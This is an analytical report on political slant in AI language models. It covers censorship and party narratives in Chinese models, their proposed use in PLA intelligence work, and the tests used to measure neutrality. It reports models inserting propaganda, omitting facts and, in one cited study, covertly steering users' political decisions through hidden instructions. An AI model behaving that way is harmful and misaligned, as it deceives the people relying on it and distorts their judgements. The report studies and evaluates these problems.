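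Evidence conflicts on whether a new owner can undo this training. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's "information guidance". But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a model that developers distilled from DeepSeek's by training it on that model's output. The original model's output stated that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the distilled model's output stated that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The result probably depends on the new training data and on whether the new developer is trying to remove the slant, which a PLA contractor has little obvious reason to do.

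### What tests of Chinese models have found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's main tester of AI models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives. The underlying rates are less dramatic than that ratio. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 followed misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

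CAISI has an interest in the outcome. Its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That is no reason to dismiss its figures, but the test covered only Chinese official narratives, so it cannot show whether American models repeat US government narratives.

In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. It was barely censored in Spanish and Arabic. These scores cannot be compared with those from September because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions. CAISI's later reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (the last with Britain's AI Security Institute) include no score for political content.

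Peer-reviewed studies report similar findings. CEIAS summarises a 2026 study in PNAS Nexus that put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time, and the Western models 0% to 3%. When the Chinese models answered, they wrote less and more often disputed the question, left out important facts or invented facts. A study in the Misinformation Review found that DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin more positively than Western models did.

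Most of these tests asked about China, but a military intelligence analyst in Beijing will mostly ask about other countries, so the CEIAS study is the most relevant. In April 2026, it put the same 40 questions about 37 countries and entities, including Taiwan, to four Chinese models, first in English and then in Chinese. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far irrelevant material about China had displaced discussion of the country in question, and a score of 2 or more counted as a failure. The table gives failure rates for the ten most sensitive topics, with Taiwan treated separately.

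| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

In the study, when asked in English how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with a sentence about Australia and then described China's commitment to peace under the Communist Party. The topic triggered these answers, and the country's friendliness to China made little difference. Questions about food, geography, education and most economic subjects got normal answers, except when they concerned Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

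An analyst would notice most of these failures at once. Of the 551 answers the study flagged, about 68% abandoned the question completely. Those answers are useless but unlikely to mislead anyone. The partial failures are more dangerous because they mix some real information about a country with Beijing's view of it.

The study acknowledges several weaknesses. It asked each question once, and it reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to hosting companies, which may add their own system prompts or run altered versions of the models. The scores also measure only inserted Chinese content, so a harsh and inaccurate account of the United States would score 0 if it did not use Beijing's language.

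### Effects outside politics

Political training might also damage work unrelated to politics. CEIAS reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. When the prompt for the same coding task mentioned something politically sensitive, such as that the code was for use in Tibet, the likelihood of severe flaws rose by up to 50%. If that is a relative increase, the rate rose from 19% to about 28% at most.

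The cause is unclear. Training a model to avoid a subject may have made it less helpful whenever that subject comes up, much as training on insecure code made other models harmful on unrelated topics. Given this result, an intelligence service might get worse work from a model on a supply database for Tibet than on the same database for Sichuan, though nobody has tested this.

There is no sign of wider damage to technical ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered 91.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 90.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. CAISI (2026) also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, although it placed the model about eight months behind the leading American models overall. A PLA unit that tested a Chinese model on mathematics and science could reasonably conclude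 that it works well.

### What the PLA and its suppliers have designed

The fullest public account of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence comes from Insikt Group, the research division of the security company Recorded Future. Its June 2025 report, with Zoe Haver as lead author, draws on PLA newspapers and journals, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publicity. Insikt did not assess whether the technical claims in these sources are true, and it warns that the people making them have reasons to exaggerate.

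The most detailed design appears in a patent from the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, part of the state-owned arms maker NORINCO. The academy applied for the patent in October 2024 and received it in May 2025. The patent proposes fine-tuning a military language model based on ChatGLM, an open-weight family from Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and Tsinghua University. The fine-tuning data would cover five kinds of intelligence: open sources, human sources, intercepted signals, maps and satellite imagery, and technical data about weapons.

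The developers first organise each kind of material differently. For instance, they turn reports from human sources into a map of who knows whom, and intercepted signals into a record of changes over time. They then build nine datasets from this material, including one of intelligence reports and one of guidelines on tactics and strategy, and use the nine to create two more. One holds the latest intelligence in a form that software can search, and the system uses it to help build the model's prompts. The other contains the examples for fine-tuning, which military specialists filter, check and add to.

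Prompt templates then give the model a role, an instruction, context, input data and an output format. The role can be an open-source analyst, a strategic analyst or a military commander. The patent claims that the finished system can help with every stage of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to evaluating the results, and can tailor products to "commanders' strategic intentions", in Insikt's translation.

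Slant could enter this design through the base model, the reports, the specialists' choices, the retrieved documents and the assigned role. The specialists have the most direct influence, because they decide what a good answer looks like. They might correct factual errors, remove politically awkward conclusions, or both. Recorded Future's summary does not give the criteria they would use. Tailoring a product to a commander's intentions could mean choosing relevant subjects, but it could also encourage the agreeable answers that PLA Daily warned about in 2026.

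PLA institutions have filed patent applications for narrower tools. Their documents name many foreign models, though naming a model does not prove that the inventors used it.

| Filed | Institution | Proposed use | Models named include |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Academy of Military Science, War Research Institute | Turning internet text into data on political and economic events | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
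| September 2024 | Academy of Military Science, Systems Engineering Institute | Summarising open sources | GPT-4, Llama, Claude, ChatGLM |
| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Processing satellite imagery | Llama 2, Code Llama |
| December 2024 | Academy of Military Science, Military Science Information Research Center | Writing Chinese news briefs from English websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen |

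Two companies sell finished products. DataExa, from Xiamen, advertises a military model called "Tianji" for more than 70 uses and claims to have trained it on years of military intelligence data. It built the model on a platform that includes ChatGLM, Meta's Llama and BLOOM, an open model from the international BigScience project. TRS, an older data company, reported 25 million yuan ($3.4 million) in revenue from its open-source intelligence business in 2024, along with 90 new defence customers. It sells an intelligence model built on a DeepSeek model and names the PLA's National Defense University among the buyers. Another TRS product, which uses DeepSeek-R1, is meant to predict how international crises will escalate.

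DeepSeek spread quickly through the Chinese military after it released its V3 and R1 models in December 2024 and January 2025. By late May 2025, Insikt had counted more than 150 mentions of the company in military and defence-industry procurement documents, though it counted some documents more than once. None of these records shows that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence, but Insikt considers such use likely, mainly because TRS claims to have supplied a model for it.

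Among hundreds of probable references to generative AI, Insikt found only three likely cases of the PLA or China's defence industry buying, or trying to buy, the technology for intelligence work. One was a system for spotting outbreaks of infectious disease.

### Neutrality as a foreign influence

Chinese security researchers disagree about where bias comes from. In June 2024, researchers at the People's Public Security University of China, which trains police, published an article about ChatGPT and intelligence work. They pointed out that an American company had developed ChatGPT and trained it largely on English text. According to Recorded Future, they warned that ChatGPT could produce convincing falsehoods based on "neoliberalism" and "ideological neutrality", and that careless use could undermine the party's ideological leadership of intelligence.

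A directive requires American analysts to be independent of political considerations. The police researchers treat a similar idea as a foreign ideology that an American model could introduce unnoticed into Chinese reports. They are right that a model can absorb assumptions from its training text. But if an intelligence service regards neutrality itself as contamination, its reviewers may "correct" an accurate assessment because it departs from doctrine.

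This is one article from a police university, and the PLA may see the matter differently. In the same month, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described an intelligence model they had built on Meta's Llama. Their main complaint was that language models invent things. In November 2023, others at the academy had suggested using generative AI to propose alternative scenarios and check analysts' conclusions for bias. They also listed "value bias" among the technology's risks.

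### Insikt's argument

Recorded Future concludes that generative AI could make Chinese intelligence less objective. Its argument has three steps:

1. A model trained on ideologically biased analysis will produce ideologically biased analysis.
2. Developers will favour ideologically compliant models because the PLA is more likely to adopt them.
3. If the PLA adopts such models, they could reinforce a reported habit of assuming the worst of foreigners, and so lead to miscalculation and escalation.

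Insikt follows the vocabulary of Directive 203. It calls the first step "very likely" and the second "likely", but for the third it uses only "could", which is not on the directive's scale. Either of the first two steps can produce a biased model without the other, so the argument does not need both. For example, a compliant base model could slant assessments even if the PLA's old reports were fair.

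The argument starts from a problem that existed before AI. Insikt cites Peter Mattis and Matthew Brazil's book *Chinese Communist Espionage* (2019) and a 2022 chapter by Brazil, whose title calls China's intelligence culture "fearful", for the claims that pressure to conform to party ideology can reduce objectivity and that China's intelligence services tend to assume the worst. A plausible reason is that analysts risk much more by playing down a foreign threat, which can look disloyal, than by exaggerating it. But Insikt calls both claims "reported", and outsiders can seldom compare a Chinese assessment with what later happened.

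### Training on biased reports

The first step has the best support because the fine-tuning experiments showed that slanted examples can shift a model's politics. The same would apply to an American agency that trained a model on slanted reports.

However, nobody has shown that the PLA's training examples are biased. Insikt's evidence shows that Chinese institutions have designed such tools and probably bought some, but Insikt examined no training data or model outputs.

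The effect should also depend on the task. A specialist checking a training example can count the destroyers in a satellite picture of a harbour, and party doctrine has no bearing on the number. A model trained on thousands of such examples could be accurate whatever the politics of the people who labelled them. Doctrine matters more when an analyst asks why three of the destroyers left port, because the specialist has no simple way to check the answer and may fall back on what the party teaches about the other country's motives.

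Most of the PLA patents fall between these extremes. Translating an English article or recording a clash as an "event" involves choices of wording that can favour one side, as the tests on African conflict data showed. The ordnance academy's system would go beyond wording, since it is meant to assess threats and recommend responses.

### Competing for military customers

Insikt's second step is an argument about incentives. Insikt cites no tender in which the PLA asked for a politically compliant model. The intelligence-related tenders it describes are for translation, question answering, report writing and fast processing. One, from a state shipbuilding institute, is for a tool that removes "sensitive content", which could mean military secrets as easily as political material.

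PLA researchers and contractors have used foreign models, which is evidence against a strict requirement that models follow party doctrine. If compliance had been decisive in 2023 and 2024, researchers would have had good reason to avoid Llama and GPT-3.5, and contractors would have had good reason not to disclose using them. But DataExa, a contractor, named Llama and BLOOM in a press release. Foreign models could also introduce assumptions that differ from party doctrine, although some give answers more favourable to Beijing when questioned in Chinese.

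The rapid move to DeepSeek in 2025 fits the second step but does not prove it. DeepSeek's models comply with Chinese rules, but they were also capable, free to download and domestic, all of which would matter to a military buyer. If compliance mattered most, older Chinese models such as ChatGLM and Qwen should have appealed about as much, yet Insikt found significantly more references to DeepSeek than to either.

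A weaker version of the second step is easier to defend. Even contractors who do not seek out compliance will probably end up with some of it in their products unless they remove it, because Chinese law has already made it a feature of the domestic models they are most likely to use. A tender that included a political test, or a contractor's score on one, would be good evidence for the stronger version.

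### Assuming the worst

The third step has the least evidence. A model that copies its service's habits does not automatically make them worse. Suppose the evidence supports a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) that a foreign exercise is hostile, but analysts habitually double the odds to 2 to 3, or 40%. A model trained on their reports would also answer 40%, so the service's estimate would be no further from 25% than before.

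The habit gets stronger if analysts treat the model as an independent second opinion. If an analyst at 40% takes the model's agreement as new evidence and doubles the odds again, the odds become 4 to 3, or 57%. Under Directive 203, the judgement moves from "unlikely" to "likely" without any new reports. Whether this happens depends on both how analysts use the model and how developers trained it.

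The Academy of Military Science researchers hope for the opposite effect, that a model will expose the analysts' biases. This could work if the model was trained on different material than the analysts learned from. For example, an analyst could ask a model based on Llama to argue against a draft. This is less likely to work with a model that specialists have fine-tuned on the service's own reports, because that model would learn the usual assumptions as the norm and might flag a dissenting analyst as biased.

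Tests of models' behaviour do not clearly show a hostile slant either. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan found that DeepSeek's choices in more than 400 crisis scenarios resembled those of models that earlier tests had identified as prone to escalation. Those models included Meta's Llama, which did not need party approval, so a preference for escalation need not come from Chinese doctrine. The Chinese models also behaved differently from one another in CSIS's later nuclear scenarios.

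The answers in the CEIAS study were often too friendly. Kimi's answer about Australia also described "extensive common interests" and a willingness to cooperate. Phrases such as "win-win cooperation" and "a shared future for mankind" recurred across models and countries. This is the party's language for foreign audiences, and a model trained on internal military reports might sound very different. But the answers show that following party doctrine can make a model understate hostility as well as exaggerate it.

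This could matter most on questions about Taiwan. In the study, when asked in English about each country's policy on Taiwan, the four models replaced much or all of the answer with irrelevant Chinese positions in 42% to 86% of cases. In Chinese, the average was 95%. A PLA planner who used such a model to judge how Japan or the Philippines would respond to a blockade might mistake Beijing's position for theirs and expect less resistance than the PLA would meet. That error would also be dangerous, but it is the opposite of the one Insikt predicts.

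## How slant is measured

To judge whether a model's answer is slanted, a tester needs a standard for what counts as unslanted. Testers use at least three such standards, and an answer can meet one and fail another.

### Three meanings of a neutral answer

Neutrality can mean equal treatment, such as helping supporters of opposed parties equally well or judging an act the same way whichever country commits it. It can also mean fidelity to the evidence, which may require an answer that favours one side. Directive 203 is closest to the second meaning, because it requires analysts to consider contrary information and still reach a judgement.

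*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a third meaning of neutrality, "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their view, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. Stray rejects the simpler idea that a neutral model should never change anyone's mind, because such a model would have to hide good arguments and important facts from its users.

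*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The paper's rule is to choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest difference |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Without the frontier requirement, a useless answer that only 10% of each side approved would count as perfectly neutral.

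The three meanings conflict when applied to the collision between country A's coast guard ship and country B's fishing boat. Suppose the radar track and other reports make it 75% likely that the ship rammed the boat on purpose. The approval figures here are invented.

| Draft's conclusion | Approval in A | Approval in B |
|---|---|---|
| The ramming was likely deliberate | 20% | 80% |
| None; the draft gives each country's account | 65% | 65% |
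| The collision was likely an accident | 80% | 20% |

Fidelity to the evidence favours the "likely deliberate" draft. Maximum equal approval favours the draft with no conclusion, which would fail Directive 203 because it avoids a difficult judgement. A tester cannot use equal treatment to choose between the drafts without also seeing what the model writes when B's ship hits A's boat in the same circumstances. Even then, a model that wrongly wrote "likely an accident" in both cases would pass the equal treatment test.

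Stray and colleagues limited their study to disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon. They do not offer their rule for disputes of fact, such as this one or whether the climate is changing. They still expect the rule to encourage accuracy, because people object to misleading arguments, but they leave testing this to future research. Their expectation seems doubtful in an international crisis, when much of a country's public may reject an accurate account of what its own forces did.

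*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) treats neutrality as something developers can only approximate. One approximation is for a model to give consistent answers whatever the user's identity. Another is for developers to publish their system prompts and the results of bias tests, so users know about the slant that remains.

### Political questionnaires

Many early studies gave models political quizzes written for people. The Political Compass Test, which Bernardelle and colleagues used in their work on personas, has 62 statements, each with four possible answers, none of them neutral.

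Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. In ten of them, the prompt included an instruction to pick one of the options. When Röttger and colleagues removed that instruction, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave invalid answers about a quarter of the time. Of 100 invalid answers they sampled, 63 gave arguments for both sides.

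Small changes in wording also moved the scores. On scales from −10 to 10, GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on economics and −1.9 on social questions when the researchers asked how it "perceives" each statement. When they told it to state its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4, further left and more libertarian. Such differences were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart.

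The researchers then had the models write blog posts and opinion pieces about the same statements. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62, and a model from the French company Mistral did so on 23. Neither switched the other way on any statement. This one-way pattern suggests that the quiz had partly measured a habit of choosing "agree".

Those models are long out of date, but the choice of questions still matters. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares models' answers to a Swiss election questionnaire with their positions on real Swiss referendums. The models looked progressive on the general questions and centrist on the concrete ones. The researchers had to drop eight budget questions that did not suit their statistical method, and so lost some of the topics on which left and right differ most.

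Questionnaires are more useful for measuring how a model's slant changes than for placing the model on a chart, because a format that stays the same cannot explain a change in the score. Graham and colleagues gave their models the Political Compass Test before and after fine-tuning, along with a German questionnaire to see whether the shift carried over to another party system. They listed the answer options in both orders and averaged the results. People wrote the questions and scoring rules, so the result does not depend on another model's judgement.

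Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* calls such tests "an imperfect proxy" and says its design could not capture long conversations. A questionnaire also covers only the disputes its writers chose, just as CAISI's test of Chinese official narratives could not reveal American ones. A model's opinion of free markets is weak evidence of how it would assess a missile programme.

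### Paired prompts

Testers can measure slant by giving a model the same task from two opposed points of view instead of asking for its opinion. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might consist of a request for a persuasive essay supporting the Democrats' health policy and a request for one supporting the Republicans'. The tasks also included stories, jokes and analysis of evidence.

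Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

| Model | Even-handedness score | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
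| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. GPT-5's lower score is harder to interpret because Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, and has found that such prompts can make a noticeable difference. The scores also do not measure which side a model favoured.

The grader separately recorded whether each answer acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused the task. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model, and Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. Anthropic has reported on political bias for each of its models since February 2025. Newer models have replaced most of those in the table.

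Testers partly choose what counts as "even-handed." Anthropic points out that if both answers had to include a word such as "although" in their first ten words, almost no model would pass. If the answers only had to be equally long, a tester would miss loaded wording. The test also covers only single answers to short prompts, not longer conversations.

In intelligence work, a model could score well by making a poorly supported case look as strong as a well-supported one. Suppose an analyst asks for the best case that the collision was deliberate and then for the best case that it was an accident. If the evidence mostly supports a deliberate ramming, an honest model should make a weaker case for an accident, but the grader would mark it down for the difference. Pairs that swap only the countries, like those Abboud and colleagues used for their war-crimes cases, avoid this problem because the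 evidence is the same in both versions.

### Charged questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that looks more like ordinary chatbot use. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version says the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military is not making the borders safer.

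GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint with charged language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when several views are legitimate
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its earlier models. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard scored above zero.

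Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and strongly liberal ones made the models less objective than strongly conservative ones did. A single average would hide these differences. An analyst in a crisis may write an alarmed question, and an intelligence service that had tested its model only with calm questions would not know how the model responds to an alarmed one.

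OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That percentage is calculated over answers on all subjects, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in a thousand concerned politics, nearly a tenth of the political answers could be biased and the estimate would still hold. The test leaves out web search, so it does not cover slant from retrieved documents.

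Stray and colleagues complain that the companies' tests are proprietary, consider only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, and lack clear definitions of terms such as "bias". The first criticism applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grader instructions.

### Ratings by people of both parties

Researchers can measure slant by asking people to judge a model's answers. Harrison (2025) reports on a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who asked Americans whether models' answers on contentious topics favoured Democrats or Republicans. Supporters of both parties thought the answers leaned left.

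The Democrats' ratings are more informative than the Republicans'. Psychologists have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views perceive even-handed coverage as biased against them. Republicans might therefore have perceived a left lean in balanced answers, but the effect should have led Democrats to perceive a right lean. Still, perceived slant does not measure accuracy, since an accurate answer can sound partisan when the facts favour one party.

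Stray and colleagues measured approval instead. They chose 20 American disputes about values, including abortion and gun control, and adapted ten questions on each from Reddit posts, some neutral and some charged. Five models answered normally. GPT-5.4 also wrote three other versions, one arguing for each side and one giving each side a short paragraph. The 7,434 participants stated their position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

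| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two-sided version best satisfied the rule of maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Each side generally approved of it almost as much as of an answer that argued its own case, but the exceptions were large. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26%. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

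Grok's ordinary answers look almost perfectly balanced on average because opposite leans cancelled out. They pleased liberals more on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Grok's answers were on the frontier for only one issue, because other answers usually pleased one side more without displeasing the other. An intelligence service that relied on a model's average score could miss similar differences in slant between countries or subjects.

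The participants were Americans recruited online who rated a finished answer without access to its sources. Readers on both sides could approve of a collision report without ever learning that the model had omitted the radar track. An intelligence service also could not apply Stray's rule literally to most of its work, because it would have to show the assessment to people in country A.

### The Washington Post audit

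The best-known recent test is an audit of chatbots that the Washington Post published in June 2026. Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya, a chatbot from the company Gab, among those tested. The Post examined whether they presented balanced answers to controversial questions, according to Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*

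The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Even Grok and Arya, which their makers position as conservative alternatives, leaned left more often than not.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Post's instructions produced much of this result. The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, and not to give "the essay" a title. The article repeats the test on two models, removing these conditions in stages.

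| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The author got results similar to the published ones when using the Post's own instructions. A 30-word limit leaves little room for a second argument. The word "essay" may also have led the models to argue one side, although its effect was within the margin of error.

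The last row depends on a judgement about which questions are in dispute. The author kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed, for example, a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans would answer no, so a model that answers no is not siding with the left. The author is openly critical of the Trump administration, but published the code and data so that others can try a different cut-off.

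The replication also showed that the Post's measure can understate slant, because an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. After the author removed the fringe questions, 95 GPT-5.5 answers remained. Only 15.8% of them gave just the left's arguments, but 67.4% were at least somewhat left of centre overall. For Claude Opus 4.8, 15.8% were left of centre and 81.1% were even-handed. GPT-5.5 therefore does lean left, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

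The word limit is unrealistic for most chatbot users, but less so for intelligence analysts. The key judgement of an assessment is often a sentence or two, and busy officials may read nothing else. If short answers bring out a model's slant, a service should test the model at the length it will use.

### Models that grade models

Most of these tests use one model to grade another, because people cannot read thousands of answers quickly or cheaply. The grader may also be slanted. If a model's answers lean three points to the left on some scale, and the grader places the centre two points too far to the left, the measured lean will be one point. If a model grades its own answers, the two leans may cancel out.

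Comparisons between models are more reliable. If the same grader scores a second model that leans five points to the left, the result will be three, and the two-point gap between the models will be correct. The gap is only accurate if the grader applies the same standard to both models, which it may not do if it rates answers in its own style more favorably. Anthropic's test, in which Claude graded two Claude models and four competitors, carries this risk.

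Anthropic checked for favouritism by having other models grade some of the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 for 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. The models' agreement makes simple favouritism less likely, but graders that learned from much of the same text could agree because they share a slant.

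Graders that mostly agree can also interpret the instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The LessWrong post describes a similar problem. Claude Fable 5 sometimes credited an answer with presenting both sides when it mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little weight, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

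Human checks help most when they concentrate on such borderline cases. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of 180 labels from the Post, but it is easy to tell whether a 30-word answer contains one argument or two. Judging whether a five-page assessment gives enough weight to an alternative explanation is much harder. A tester could also plant a known slant in some texts, for instance by deleting one relevant report, and count how often the grader detects it.

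### Testing against Directive 203

None of these tests used intelligence assessments, but the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing has asked for one that would. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the staff asks how to verify that a model meets Directive 203's standards of objectivity, independence from political considerations and traceability to sources. It worries that models invent sources and can give different outputs for identical inputs, and says nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved that way.

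No results of such a test appear to be public. The closest published work concerns reports on computer attacks. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes CyberThreat-Eval, which tests models on three stages of an analyst's work: sorting 488 articles, searching for further information, and drafting a report. Analysts judge the drafts on criteria including factual accuracy, appropriate confidence and usefulness. The models sorted articles adequately, but none produced drafts that analysts would accept when the task required working out who was behind a complex attack.

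Some of the models tested were of GPT-4's generation, so current ones may do better. CyberThreat-Eval comes from a single organisation that did not publish all of its experts' criteria, and it does not measure political slant. But it does show that analysts can grade drafts on some of the qualities Directive 203 requires, including whether a judgement is stated with the right confidence.

Some of the Directive's rules would be easy to test. A simple program could check that a draft uses the approved probability terms and never puts confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. A person could compare each claim with the report it cites. Objectivity and political independence are harder to test because a single draft that favours country A may just reflect the evidence. A tester would need to give the model many sets of reports, swap the countries in half of them, and run each set several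 times. Analysts who don't know the purpose of the test would then grade the drafts.

### Forecasts and outcomes

When a model gives probabilities, a tester can compare them with what later happened. The signed forecast error, which would reveal the slant in the naval archive, is:

signed error = (1/*n*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)

Here *f*ᵢ is the forecast for case *i*, *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and *n* is the number of cases. A positive result means the model overstated the danger. Calculating the result separately for each country shows whether the model overstates the danger from one more than from another.

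| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of a hostile act | 46% | 31% |
| Share of cases with a hostile act | 30% | 30% |
| Signed error | +16 points | +1 point |

The model overstates the threat from A by 16 points and the threat from B by one. With 100 independent cases for each country, chance would usually move these figures by no more than about nine points either way, so the error for A is probably real, while the error for B is indistinguishable from zero. With only 20 cases for each, chance could move the figures by about 20 points either way, and the error for A could also be due to chance. Many forecasts about a single crisis provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts because they tend to be right or wrong together.

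Forecasters more often use the Brier score, the average of (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)², which does not show whether the forecasts are too high or too low. If 30% of the cases end in a hostile act, a model that always forecasts 46% and one that always forecasts 14% both score 0.236, although the first overstates the threat and the second understates it. A tester needs both measures, because a model that always forecasts 30% has a signed error of zero even though it gives dangerous and quiet weeks the same forecast.

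A signed error alone is not enough to identify its cause. The model may have learned a hostile view of A from slanted text, or A may have become more peaceful since the model's training data ended. The record of outcomes can also be slanted, if the people who compile it label A's ambiguous acts hostile and excuse B's. A warning can also change the outcome. If a forecast leads B to reinforce its border and A then calls off an attack, the correct warning will be counted as an exaggeration.

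Many intelligence judgements can never be checked against an outcome. Events may never show whether A would have attacked if B had left its border undefended. The National Intelligence Council's judgement about Venezuela concerned who had directed a gang's movements, and the gang's later actions would not necessarily settle that. Checking against outcomes can also miss omission and framing, which need not change any probability. In such cases, a tester can still swap the countries and compare the two drafts, but this cannot show that either draft is correct.

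## What reduces slant, and who defines neutrality

An intelligence service that has measured a slant in a model can rely on people to catch it, compare the model with others, retrain it, or keep better records of how analysts reach each judgement. Governments can require vendors to supply neutral models, but then somebody has to define "neutral". Developers can also filter the pretraining data, though a crude filter can remove one side's account of a subject.

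### Human review

CIA Director John Ratcliffe has insisted that people will still make the decisions when the agency uses AI. This protects an assessment from a slanted model only if people can work with the model without absorbing its slant. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested this on 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans.

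The participants chatted with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made it liberal for one group, conservative for another and neutral for a third, and the researchers did not mention that it might be biased. In one task, each participant played a mayor dividing money among four services. They drew up a budget, discussed it with the model and submitted a final version. The table shows the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, when the model's politics were opposite to the participant's.

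| Group | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

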